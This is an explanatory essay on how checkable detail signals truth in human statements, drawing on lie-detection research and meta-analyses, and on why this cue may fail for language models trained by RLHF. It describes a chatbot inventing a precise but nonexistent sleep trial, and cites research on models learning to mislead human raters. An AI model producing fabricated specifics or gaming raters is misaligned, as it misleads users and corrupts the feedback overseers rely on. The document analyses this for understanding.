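# Checkable detail as a sign of truth, in human liars and in language models

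## What counts as a checkable detail, and who judges it

A checkable detail is one that someone other than the speaker could confirm or refute, such as a named witness, a card payment, a date or a cited paper. Psychologists who study lying find that truthful accounts tend to contain more of these details than false ones, and some have based interview methods on this difference. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it harder to treat detail as a sign of truth, because they can write false answers full of names, figures and references. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a rater who mistakes detail for truth can affect how a model answers other people.

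Suppose police ask a man where he was on Tuesday evening. He says he sat in a café that smelled of burnt milk, with rain drumming on the awning. He also says he paid for two coffees by card at ten past seven, and that his friend Daniel Osei stayed with him until closing.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a glass of cold water at bedtime helps people fall asleep faster. The model answers yes and cites a 2017 trial by Hartwell and Lindqvist in which 214 adults fell asleep 23 per cent sooner over eight weeks. The answer is wrong, and the trial does not exist.

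### Kinds of detail

The burnt milk and the rain are perceptual details, meaning things a speaker reports having seen, heard, felt, smelled or tasted. They may be true, but by Thursday nobody can check what the café smelled like. The card payment and the friend are checkable because the bank keeps a record and Osei can answer questions.

Vrij, Leal and Fisher (2018), in *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, give the usual list of checkable details. It includes activities done with a named person, witnessed by a named person, or recorded by a security camera. It also includes phone calls, text messages, card purchases and receipts, since they leave a trace. Kleinberg, Nahari and Verschuere (2016), in *Using the verifiability of details as a test of deception*, ask for an "identifiable" person, which is slightly looser than a named one. In one of their examples,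 a speaker mentions her neighbour's daughter without naming her. The detail counts because the police could find the daughter, whereas a chat with "a lady in the shop" does not count.

The same example shows that perceptual and checkable details overlap. The speaker saw the daughter kissing her boyfriend on the doorstep, and two other people could confirm it. Coders therefore work in two passes. They first mark every perceptual, spatial or temporal detail in a statement, then decide whether an investigator could in principle verify each one. In an early experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, two coders agreed on about 78 per cent of the details in the first pass and 88 per cent of the verifiability decisions in the second. A third coder settled the rest.

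Coders never telephone the neighbour to check. A detail counts as "verifiable" if somebody could check it, so a liar who names a real friend scores as well for that detail as an honest person does. Masip (2017), in *Deception detection*, even includes activities in places where the suspect *believes* there are surveillance cameras. Such a detail counts even if the cameras are dummies, because that definition depends on the risk the speaker thought he was taking.

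A checkable detail may not have been checked, and a check may show that it is false. If a detective rings the bank and the bank finds no payment, she has checked the detail and found it false. If the bank does find the payment, she has confirmed that the man's card was in the café at ten past seven, but not yet that the man was there. A guide for investigators from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, similarly warns that confirming a named person exists does not show that he was at the event. It also warns that someone who spent the evening alone, or who doesn't know which cameras filmed him, may have nothing checkable to offer and still be telling the truth.

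The chatbot's trial is as checkable as the card payment, because anyone can search for Hartwell and Lindqvist and find that the citation is false. A fabricated specific is a precise name, number, date, quotation or reference that a model produced and that is false or does not exist. CREST's warning about the named friend also applies here. A model can cite a real paper that doesn't contain the result in question, so checking that the paper exists does little to confirm the result.

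Kleinberg and colleagues' criteria concern what a speaker did and who saw it, so strictly they do not cover citations. They say their method suits accounts of events and is less relevant to opinions. But a third party can look up a citation, just as they can look up the card payment, so both are checkable in the wider sense.

### The investigator and the rater

An investigator judges the alibi. She has one person's statement, wants to know whether it is true, and can wait for the bank's reply before deciding. Masip reports that outside the laboratory people mostly catch lies this way, through physical evidence, other people's accounts or a confession, and often long after the lie was told.

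The chatbot's answer goes to a rater, a person who scores or compares model answers. Often the rater sees two answers to the same question side by side and picks one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants indicated which answer they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A rater may well prefer the true answer if she can tell which it is, but she does not rate truth separately.

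An annotator usually has little time and many items to judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), each of the 32 trained annotators made 100 comparisons, or 200 for the ten who worked on both sets of conversations. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took about seven minutes per comparison, though they had two long answers and a source document to read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters saw one model answer with its supporting argument and had to decide which of two options was correct. They had up to three minutes for questions about a text and ten for computer programs. The texts averaged 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), perhaps 3,700 English words. Most adults need around a quarter of an hour to read that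 much, so the raters could not read the whole text in the time allowed.

Raters vary in expertise as much as in the time they are given. Most of Wen and colleagues' raters for the reading task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is at the high end for both: its 51 raters were expert lawyers, who could skip any task outside their own area, and the organisers suggested a limit of 20 minutes per evaluation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the number of raters, their qualifications and their instructions as choices that each developer makes, and finds that existing systems make them in strikingly different ways. Chatbot users ask about drug doses, tax law and medieval history, so the person comparing two answers has probably not always studied the subject, though this is an inference from the range of questions and not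 a measured share.

The judgements are also noisy. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favoured the same answer 68 per cent of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When preferences are this unsteady, an eye-catching surface feature such as a precise-looking citation could plausibly tip a fair number of decisions.

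Some raters are ordinary users rather than recruits, and others are language models. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes, without confirmation from OpenAI, that these choices will help train a later model. Developers also use language models as raters, called model judges. CH-Wang and colleagues note that this is increasingly common because a model's verdicts are cheaper and easier to collect than a person's.

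### From ratings to training

Developers turn ratings into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, they train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a large gap means near certainty. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive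 to score every answer at this stage. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. A habit among raters can raise both the approval and the prediction without making answers more correct. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training, and Lambert describes another part that rewards answers a program can verify, but RLHF remains the main way people's tastes enter a model.

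### How well people detect lies unaided

A rater who cannot look anything up has to rely on how an answer reads. The closest large body of evidence concerns people listening to other people. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 judges tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or equipment. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds. On average, the judges classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50. Averages for the 292 groups of judges ranged from 31 to 73 per cent.

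The judges also leaned towards belief. They called between 55 and 57 per cent of statements true, depending on how one weights the studies, although in most groups exactly half of the statements were lies. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 48 per cent of the lies. Masip describes one explanation, the adaptive lie detector theory, which holds that people without a good clue reasonably assume truth because most of what they hear in daily life is true. The theory also fits the finding that the lean shrinks or even reverses in police officers, who meet more lies.

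How often judges' lean towards belief misleads them depends on how many of the statements they judge are false. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, taking into account that most experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies. If nine statements in ten were true and the judges' success rates for truths and lies stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise to about 60 per cent (0.9 × 61.3 + 0.1 × 47.6), and about 91 per cent of the statements they accepted would be true. The judges would be no better at telling truths from lies, and would still accept more than half of the lies.

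The 54 per cent figure cannot be applied directly to raters. Bond and DePaulo's judges mostly watched and heard a speaker, while a rater reads text, and a model that cites a trial that does not exist need not be trying to deceive anyone. But a rater with a few minutes per item, like the laboratory judges, must decide before seeing any outside evidence.

### Measuring a sign of truth: d and AUC

Researchers commonly use an effect size, *d*, to express how well a feature such as checkable detail separates true statements from false ones. Here, *d* is the average number of checkable details in the true statements minus the average in the false ones, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts vary within each set. A *d* of 0 means the two averages are equal, and a *d* of 1 means the true average is one standard deviation higher. A negative *d* means the false statements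 contain more checkable details on average.

The AUC (area under the curve) puts the same information in a form that is easier to picture. It is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores in both sets follow normal, bell-shaped distributions with the same spread σ, one measure converts into the other. The difference between a true score and a false score is then itself normal, with mean *d*σ and standard deviation σ√2, and the chance that it comes out above zero is

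AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For *d* = 0.49 the formula gives Φ(0.346), or about 0.64. For *d* = 0 it gives 0.50. The equal-spread assumption is often only roughly right for counts of details, which cannot fall below zero and which a few very talkative people can push far up, so a converted figure is an approximation.

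An AUC of 0.64 does not mean that an investigator would judge 64 per cent of single statements correctly. She sees one statement at a time and must set a cut-off, and under the same assumptions the best cut-off would make her right about 60 per cent of the time when half the statements are lies. The rater's position fits the AUC more directly. Give her one true answer and one false one, let her always choose the one with more checkable detail, and the AUC is the share of pairs she gets right. (Many real pairs hold two true answers or two false ones, and there the rule cannot help her find the truth.)

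Bond and DePaulo also report a *d* of about 0.40 for people's unaided ability to tell truths from lies. It measures how differently judges rate the two, and where possible they divided the difference by the variation among judges, not among statements. It therefore should not go into the formula as if it were based on a count of details.

All of these quantities depend on who produced the statements. A count of checkable details that gives an AUC of 0.64 for people's alibis might give 0.50 or less for a chatbot's answers. At 0.50, choosing the more detailed answer would be no better than tossing a coin, and below 0.50 it would be worse. Raters who treat detail as a sign of truth could therefore be misled when a model writes the answers.

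## Why human liars avoid details that can be checked

A truthful speaker can describe an event from memory, while a liar has to invent at least part of it. The liar also has to think about what an investigator might check. Psychologists have developed a way to score statements based on each difference. Reality monitoring is based on what memories contain, and the verifiability approach is based on what liars are afraid to say.

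### What a real memory contains

Research on reality monitoring began with people's judgements of their own memories. Psychologists already knew that people use general knowledge to fill gaps in what they see and read, and so remember things that were never there. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, the memory researcher Marcia Johnson recalls wondering why this doesn't go much further and leave people in "a dysfunctional land of fabrication".

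Johnson and Carol Raye published their answer in 1981. When a woman locks her front door, she sees the key and feels it turn at a particular place and time, so her memory should hold perceptual detail and context. If she only meant to lock the door, her memory comes from her own thinking. It should hold fewer sights and sounds and more traces of thinking, such as planning or reasoning, which Johnson and Raye called cognitive operations. People use these differences, mostly without noticing, to decide whether something happened. Johnson explains elsewhere that they sometimes decide wrongly because the memory is incomplete or ambiguous.

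In 1988 Johnson and her colleagues published a 39-item questionnaire on which people rated their own memories. In 1992 the psychologist Alonso-Quecuty applied the idea to other people's statements, scoring testimony for similar features to separate true statements from false ones. This use of the idea also assumes that a lie reads like an imagined memory. But a liar who describes a real evening from the week before is drawing on a real memory, so his account may have all the sights and sounds that the theory predicts for a true one.

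To score a statement by reality monitoring, coders count details (sometimes adjusting for the statement's length), rate each feature on a scale, or note only whether each feature is present. They have no standard list of features. One common version has eight criteria, and another has four: visual, auditory, spatial and temporal details.

Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, pooled 251 effect sizes from 40 studies that compared accounts of real and invented events. Accounts of real events had higher total scores (*d* = 0.54, or an AUC of about 0.65 by the conversion formula). Results varied across the eight separate criteria. The last column of the table gives the estimated error for each criterion, meaning the share of accounts that fall on the wrong side of the other group's average. For example, about 29 per cent of invented accounts have more temporal detail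 than the average real one.

| Criterion | What coders look for | *d* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | When things happened, and in what order | 0.51 | 28.7% |
| Reconstructability | Whether a reader could piece the event together | 0.44 | 31.3% |
| Realism | Whether the story seems realistic | 0.42 | 32.1% |
| Clarity | Whether the account is clear and vivid | 0.36 | 34.5% |
| Sensory information | Sights, sounds and other sensations | 0.36 | 34.6% |
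| Spatial information | Places, and where people and things were | 0.25 | 39.1% |
| Feelings | Emotions during the event | 0.02 | 48.9% |
| Cognitive operations | Thoughts and reasoning | −0.11 | 45.3% |

Six of the eight criteria appear more in accounts of real events than in invented ones, as Johnson and Raye's theory implies. Cognitive operations are very slightly more common in invented accounts, which the theory also implies, and feelings don't help to tell the two apart. Time is the only criterion for which Gancedo and colleagues expect nearly all similar studies to find a difference in the same direction. They calculate that some studies could well find more of the other five, such as clarity and realism, in invented accounts.

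Among sensory details, sights and sounds both distinguished real from invented accounts, and sounds did so better, with an error of 23 per cent. Smells did not, but only one study, of 80 people, had measured them. The difference it found could easily have been chance, and speakers hardly ever mentioned smells. There is little evidence that investigators should give any weight to the burnt milk in the café alibi, even though it seems like something only a person who was there would think of.

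The size of the difference also varied with the speaker's age. For perceptual and contextual features taken together, it was *d* = 1.21 in children aged three to eight, 0.42 in older children and 0.51 in adults, though results for the youngest group varied enormously between studies. Counting details gave a larger difference (0.52) than rating them on a scale (0.28). The difference was also larger when truthful speakers had only watched the event on video (0.54) than when they had lived through it (0.34). Gancedo and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for courts, which need to know whether a complainant lived through an event. Someone who only watched a similar event also has a real memory full of sights and sounds.

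Another reason they advise against using the total score as evidence in court is that, depending on the version, it would mistake between 20 and 30 per cent of invented accounts for real ones. They consider this incompatible with the presumption of innocence. A low score doesn't show that somebody is lying either, since an honest witness may have forgotten or may not want to cooperate. Nearly all the studies also took place in laboratories, where a liar has little to lose.

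### The liar's dilemma

A liar with a good imagination could get around reality monitoring by making up sights and sounds. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher therefore looked at what liars are trying to achieve, and based the verifiability approach on the strategies liars use.

Harvey, Vrij and colleagues explain in *Insurance Based Lie Detection* why liars avoid details that can be checked. People tend to believe detailed statements, so a liar who wants to seem honest can't just say as little as possible. But investigators often compare what a suspect says with other evidence, and each detail they can check gives them a chance to catch him lying. He can solve both problems by giving plenty of detail that nobody can check.

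*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who says he had just lit a cigarette in the park when a rabbit startled him. He dropped the cigarette on the wet grass and swore, because it was the last in the packet. The story is vivid, and a coder using reality monitoring would find many details to count. But the man names no witness and describes nothing that would have left a record, so an investigator has nothing to check.

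Truth tellers, by contrast, usually tell it as it is, according to Harvey and colleagues. Innocent people tend to think their innocence is obvious, so they talk freely about whatever they remember, whether or not it can be checked.

If the man with the café alibi was really burgling a house on Tuesday evening, claiming that he paid by card is risky because the police can check his bank records and find no payment. If he names Daniel Osei, Osei has to agree to lie for him and tell the same story. Mentioning the rain on the awning carries no such risk, and if it did rain that evening, he can even do so truthfully.

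On the reality monitoring account, liars only lack memories, so a liar with a vivid imagination could match an honest speaker on every kind of detail. The verifiability approach adds that liars fear being checked, so even an imaginative liar should give fewer checkable details than an honest speaker.

### How coders score a statement

Coders mark the perceptual, spatial and temporal details in a statement and then decide which of them are checkable. A checkable detail has to relate to an activity that involved an identifiable companion, had an identifiable witness or left some kind of record.

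Kleinberg and colleagues apply the rule to two sentences. In the first, a woman and her husband notice the neighbour's daughter as they park. It has six details: the husband, the parking, the place outside the house, the daughter, the kiss and the doorstep. All six are checkable because the husband was there throughout. In the second, somebody gets home and realises that a phone is missing from a pocket. It has only two details, the moment of getting back and the house, and neither is checkable because the speaker mentions no witness or record. The missing phone does not count as a detail, although it is the point of the sentence.

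In a longer example from Verschuere and colleagues, a student describes buying lunch. He looked through the food at the cafeteria, checked whether there was anything vegan and chose a tempeh sandwich at one of the stands. The person at the counter told him it would take five minutes. Coders found nine details: six perceptual, two spatial and one temporal. They did not count his remarks that he had not eaten breakfast, that he felt overwhelmed and that he wasn't sure of the stand's name. In the second pass, they treated the unnamed person at the counter as an identifiable witness because an investigator who knew the place and time could find out who was working there.

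Coders have to use some judgement. They count an unnamed server at a known counter as a witness, but not "the lady in the shop". Mentioning a named friend who was present can also raise the score by several details, because even small things that the speaker and the friend did or saw together become checkable.

### The first experiment

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, tested the idea on 38 people. Each spent half an hour on ordinary activities, such as having a coffee or visiting a bookshop. The experimenters waited until the participants were back in the laboratory before telling some to write a true account of that half-hour and others to write an entirely false one.

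The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers and about as many uncheckable ones. Nahari and colleagues then tried to sort the 38 statements into true and false using three measures. They sorted 30 correctly (79 per cent) using the number of checkable details, 27 (71 per cent) using the ratio of checkable to uncheckable details, and 24 (63 per cent) using the number of all details. The last two measures were less accurate because they included uncheckable details, which liars and truth tellers gave in about equal numbers.

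These percentages are rough because the experiment included so few people. The advantage of counting checkable details over counting all details amounts to six statements. The experiment also makes it hard to tell why the liars gave fewer checkable details. They may have been afraid of checks, as the verifiability approach holds. But a person who invents a whole half hour has no real companion or receipt to mention, and that alone would lower the count.

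### Why a warning helps truth tellers more

Most lie-detection methods work less well once suspects know how the methods work. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, tested whether theirs had the same weakness. They collected written statements from 44 mock criminals, who had stolen an exam on a university campus, and 43 innocent people, who had gone about their normal business there. The mock criminals claimed to have done the same as the innocent people. Before the participants wrote their statements, the experimenters told half of them that someone would check whether the details were verifiable. Researchers now call this warning the information protocol.

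The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to give more checkable details, which made the two easier to tell apart. Verschuere and colleagues calculate from the original data that warned truth tellers gave 17.9 checkable details on average and warned liars 7.0, a *d* of 1.14 or an AUC of roughly 0.79. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* is wide, from 0.49 to 1.78, and when they repeated this half of the experiment they found less than half the effect.

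Only truth tellers can make much use of the warning. Harvey and colleagues point out that truth tellers don't at first say everything they know. An honest man may leave out a card payment because it seems dull and he doesn't realize an investigator would care about it. Once he knows, he can search his memory for receipts, phone calls and people who saw him. A liar also learns that he should give such details, but he has few true ones, and each false one could expose him.

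Some lies are harder than others to detect by looking for checkable details. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a liar can hide one false claim inside an account of his real daily routine, most of which would survive a check. Insurance claims are also difficult, they write, because much of the story may be uncheckable even if it is true. For example, an honest person whose phone was stolen from a bag usually has no witness to the theft. In an experiment on such claims, coding for checkable details classified 57.5 per cent of statements correctly without a warning, not much better than guessing, and 77.5 per cent with one. The warning has since become standard in research on the method.

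Harvey and colleagues tried to improve on the warning about checkable details by adding a model statement. Of their 80 volunteers, 40 had had something worth between £100 and £1,000 lost, broken or stolen in the previous three years, and they made honest claims. The other 40 made false ones. An on-screen interviewer told all of them that liars prefer to avoid verifiable details, explained which kinds of detail were verifiable and said that an analyst might check some or all of what they wrote. Half of the volunteers then read the model statement, a 377-word account of a day at a motor race that included named companions, photographs and videos. A model statement shows claimants how much to write and what kind of detail to include. Verschuere and colleagues put the difference in checkable details between honest and false claims in the model-statement group at *d* = 1.22. This comparison was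 not randomized, however, because the claimants' own histories determined whether they made honest or false claims.

### What a named witness proves

CREST's *A short guide to aid in deception detection* adapts this research for working interviewers. It recommends the technique for cooperative interviewees and covers what to do at the start of the interview, which kinds of detail matter, and what can go wrong.

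The guide warns that a named person's existence does not prove the account. This applies directly to the coding rule, under which a name counts before anyone has followed it up. If a burglar names his real friend Daniel Osei, the lie comes out only when a detective asks Osei where he was, and perhaps not even then if Osei is loyal. A high count therefore partly reflects details that the investigator still has to check.

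CREST also advises investigators not to use the technique if they want a suspect to overestimate how much they know, probably because asking for checkable details shows that they still need them.

### Two meta-analyses

In 2021 two teams pooled the experiments on checkable details. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found that truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars (*g* = 0.42). Hedges' *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size and is interpreted the same way. For checkable details as a share of all details, the effect was *g* = 0.49.

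Verschuere's group carried out the other, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), which combined 28 comparisons. It found *d* = 0.49 for the number of checkable details, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74, or AUCs from about 0.57 to 0.70. It found the same *d* for the proportion of details that were checkable.

The close agreement is reassuring because Vrij and Nahari, who helped invent the method, were on Palena's team but not the other. But both teams summarised the same young field in the same year, presumably drawing on many of the same experiments, so their results are not two independent confirmations.

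Neither team found good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details than truth tellers do, which one might expect if liars replaced checkable details with uncheckable ones. Liars seem to leave checkable details out without putting anything in their place. An investigator should therefore look for missing checkable details, and should not treat uncheckable ones as suspicious in themselves.

Palena and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on whether the interviewer had used the information protocol and on whether the statement described an event. For the share of checkable details, the effect also depended on the medium in which people gave their statements. Verschuere's group found a substantially larger effect for suspects' alibis. That makes sense, because an innocent person may well have met people, used a phone or paid for something while they were elsewhere.

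The difference in checkable detail between liars and truth-tellers was also smaller when speakers had an incentive to seem credible. This is less encouraging for police work, where nearly every suspect has a strong incentive. Motivated liars may try harder to supply checkable details, or find less risky ways to do so. But laboratory rewards are small and real suspects face real checks, so it isn't clear whether the difference would shrink further in a police station.

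Overall, an effect size of 0.4 to 0.5 is modest but useful. It would let an investigator sort about six statements in ten correctly in an even mix of truths and lies. She would do better with alibis, and better still if she then checked the details.

### Judging by detail alone

Coding a statement word by word takes training and time. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, asked whether ordinary people could get much of the benefit from a single quick judgement, and told them to ignore everything except detail. Other approaches had used many signs. One American programme trained airport staff to look for 92 of them and cost 900 million dollars. Most such signs are weak, with a median *d* of 0.10 in an earlier review of 88, and people struggle to combine them when they conflict.

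In the detailedness heuristic, a judge rates how much a statement says about people, places, actions, objects and times, and how complete, concrete or striking it seems. A high rating counts as a sign of truth. In most studies of the heuristic, the judges did not know that the research was about lying, and the researchers inferred truthfulness from the ratings.

In the early studies, judges read students' handwritten accounts of their last 15 minutes on campus. Half of the writers were telling the truth, and the other half were lying, having just acted out the theft of an exam. Each judge rated 16 statements on a scale from −100 to +100. One group rated how truthful the statements were, using any signs they liked, while others rated only how verifiable or how rich in detail they were. In the second and third studies, judges who rated truthfulness gave true statements an average of 27 and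 false ones 25. Judges who rated richness of detail gave true statements an average of 37 and false ones 15. The judges of truthfulness had a financial incentive to be accurate and said they were highly motivated, so lack of effort probably does not explain why they failed to tell true statements from false ones.

The table gives the results of all nine studies. A larger *d* means that judges rated true and false statements further apart.

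| Study | Judges | Judging only detail | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | *d* = 0.89 (checkable details) | *d* = 0.10, any signs |
| 2 and 3 | 338 | *d* = 1.11 (richness of detail); 1.05 (checkable details) | *d* = 0.06, any signs |
| 4 | 192 | *d* = 0.75 | *d* = 0.01, any signs |
| 5 | 150 | *d* = 1.02, not told about lies; 0.97, told | None |
| 6 | 4 interviewers | 79% correct | None |
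| 7 | 171 | *d* = 1.73 | *d* = 0.21, looking away |
| 8 | 146 | 58.9% correct | 54.3% correct, four signs |
| 9 | 405 | 66.4% correct | 59.1% correct, four signs |

These values of *d* are not directly comparable with the much smaller ones in the meta-analyses. Verschuere and colleagues compared each judge's ratings of true and false statements and measured how consistent the difference was across judges, whereas the meta-analyses compared the statements themselves. For the second and third studies, Verschuere and colleagues also calculated how well the average rating of each statement separated true from false, which allows a fairer comparison. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.75 for the two judgements of detail, compared with 0.53 and 0.61 for free judgement. When a cut-off taken from one study was tested on the other, the detail ratings classified 65 to 70 per cent of statements correctly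 and free judgement 50 to 52 per cent.

Even these figures describe groups of judges, and averaging many people's ratings removes much of their individual error. The figures also depend on the statements. Trained coders had already found an average of 8.3 checkable details in the true alibis and 3.5 in the false ones (*d* = 0.69), so the judges had a real difference to notice. The coders' count converts to an AUC of about 0.69 by the conversion formula. Untrained judges therefore did about as well as word-by-word coding, or slightly better, and in the fourth study they needed only about a minute per statement.

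The later studies tested the rule under different conditions. In the fifth, telling judges that some statements were lies made little difference, so their stereotypes about liars did not override the rule. In the sixth, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, scored each one from 0 to 10 for detail and called everyone who scored six or more truthful. They were right about 91 per cent of the truth tellers and 67 per cent of the liars. In the seventh, judges who attended only to whether a speaker looked away could barely tell lies from truths, which showed that simplicity alone does not make a rule work.

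In the eighth and ninth studies, each judge decided whether individual statements were true, so these results are the easiest to compare with the 54 per cent accuracy that people usually achieve unaided. Some judges considered only how detailed each statement was, while others also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of poor memory. Considering these extra cues lowered accuracy by about five percentage points in the eighth study and seven in the ninth.

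How well the heuristic works depends on the kind of statement. Verschuere and colleagues showed that it works for accounts of personal experience when truth tellers were able and willing to give specifics. The liars in their research lied because an experimenter told them to, and someone with more at stake might add detail on purpose. Verschuere and colleagues also suggest that other signs may work better for material such as fake news. The heuristic fails on text written by a language model.

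## Doubts about the value of detail among human speakers

Until 2020, nearly all the evidence for checkable detail came from the people who invented the method. A review that year found 13 published reports on the verifiability approach, and Nahari, Vrij or Fisher had co-written every one. Designers of a method sometimes report larger effects than outsiders do. The results also varied widely, from *d* = −0.03 in a study of fabricated trauma symptoms to 1.22 for the insurance claims with a model statement.

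### A replication with half the effect

Verschuere and colleagues therefore repeated the half of the exam-theft experiment in which everyone received the warning about checks. They preregistered the study by publishing their predictions, coding rules and planned analysis before collecting data. On a Dutch campus, 34 people stole and copied a statistics exam while 38 others spent 15 minutes on their ordinary business. All 72 then learned that they were suspects and wrote an account of those 15 minutes. Anyone the interviewer believed would enter a draw for one of four €35 prizes.

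| Average per statement | Truth tellers | Liars | *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable details | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 (0.02 to 0.98) |
| Uncheckable details | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 (−0.09 to 0.86) |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 (0.31 to 1.29) |
| Words | 183 | 151 | 0.36 (−0.11 to 0.84) |

Truth tellers again gave more checkable details than liars, which was the main prediction. But the effect was less than half the original *d* of 1.14, and the interval only just excludes zero. One honest participant gave 43 checkable details. Without that person, *d* is 0.46 and the interval includes zero.

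Differences between the two experiments might explain the gap. The original participants had 30 minutes on campus, which gave honest people more time to meet a friend or buy something. The Dutch coders may also have been less skilled than the method's inventors. Only 46 per cent of the participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details, although the method depends on liars fearing a check. Among those who did expect one, *d* was 0.64, but the group was so small that the interval ran from −0.09 to 1.38.

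The original estimate, which came from about 22 people in each group, may also have been too high. With groups that small, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.61 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true effect is 0.5, every experiment of that size that reaches significance overstates it, and journals that prefer significant results will publish the overestimates. Large replication projects have found that effects shrink by about half on average, as this one did.

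The same criticism applies to research on signs of lying in general. An earlier review found that the more often researchers had studied a sign, the smaller its effect tended to be. Verschuere and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by the psychologist Timothy Luke, which put the effect for richness of detail at only *d* = 0.30. Luke had 24 estimates from 883 people, or about 37 per estimate, so even that figure comes from small experiments.

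The replication's effect of 0.50 is close to the pooled effect of 0.49 from the 2021 meta-analysis. About half a standard deviation is therefore a reasonable working estimate for warned suspects with an alibi, though it may be too high if null results have gone unpublished.

### Counting every detail did better

Counting all details separated truth tellers from liars better than counting only the checkable ones. Verschuere and colleagues obtained the data from the original experiment and found the same pattern, with a *d* of 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for checkable details.

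In the replication, honest people gave more checkable and more uncheckable details than liars did. This is awkward for the verifiability approach. If liars replace checkable details with safe ones, they should give at least as many uncheckable details as honest people. Reality monitoring can explain the result without assuming that liars fear checks, because honest people have a memory to draw on and liars don't. Verschuere and colleagues invoke Ockham's razor to argue that researchers should count every detail and drop the second round of coding unless it adds something.

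The spread of the counts may explain why the total did so well. If the numbers of checkable and uncheckable details varied independently, the truth tellers' totals would have a standard deviation of about 14. The actual figure was 10, so people who gave many details of one kind tended to give few of the other (a correlation of about −0.5). This would make sense if checkability depended largely on whether people had company. A student who spent the quarter-hour with a friend would have mostly checkable details to report, while one who walked around alone would have mostly uncheckable ones, though both might remember the same amount. Counting both kinds of detail together removes this effect of company.

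However, it isn't settled whether checkable detail or total detail is the better measure. The intervals for the two overlap heavily, and in the first experiment on the method, checkable detail sorted true statements from false ones better than total detail did.

Vrij, one of the method's inventors, has questioned the value of simply counting details. In *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021) report two complaints they often hear from investigators. The first is that nobody can count every detail during an interview. The second is that nobody knows how many details an honest person should give, because some people talk more than others and some events offer more to describe. Across 17 samples, the new details people added when interviewers asked for the story a second time also separated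 truth tellers from liars by only *d* = 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the first telling.

The two complaints also apply to a count of checkable details, which takes longer to make and has no agreed threshold. To correct for talkativeness, the method's inventors compare each person's checkable details with their uncheckable ones. In the replication this ratio did not reliably separate the groups (*d* = 0.24, interval −0.23 to 0.72), although the proportion of checkable details did better in the pooled studies.

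These experiments did not test a better argument for checkability. Once a liar knows that investigators count details, he should find checkable details harder to fake than sights and sounds, provided he expects a check and lacks the facts.

### Lies about a job

Both conditions can fail at once. *The Lies we Live* (Jupe, Vrij and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to 31 people in full-time work. An interviewer questioned each of them three times, once about their real job, once about a job they had picked from a list and pretended to have, and once about a pretend job they knew little about. They had at least a week to prepare. The interviewer asked them to describe their workplace, a memorable experience, a typical day hour by hour, and something that had happened at work in the past week.

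On average, people gave 75 checkable details about their real job, 76 about the job they had picked and 67 about the unfamiliar one. None of the differences was statistically significant. The sample was small, so the gap between the real and the unfamiliar job (*d* = 0.26) could still reflect a modest real effect. But the study showed no sign of the large differences researchers had found with alibis.

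Some participants looked up the job online or in a telephone directory, one talked to somebody who did it, and another visited a workplace to watch. Participants could also borrow from their own lives. An administrator posing as an accountant, for example, could describe the desks, kitchen and colleagues in the office where she really worked. Coders would count nearly all of this material as checkable. In this study they classed about 94 per cent of all details as checkable, compared with 29 per cent of the truth tellers' details in the campus replication. With the proportion so high overall, it could hardly differ between truths and lies.

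Jupe and colleagues, who include two of the method's inventors, offer several reasons for the failure. The interviewer had not given the warning about checkable details, because the interviews came from an older project with a different purpose. Participants also had no reason to think anyone would telephone the supposed employer, and a real job applicant might be more careful.

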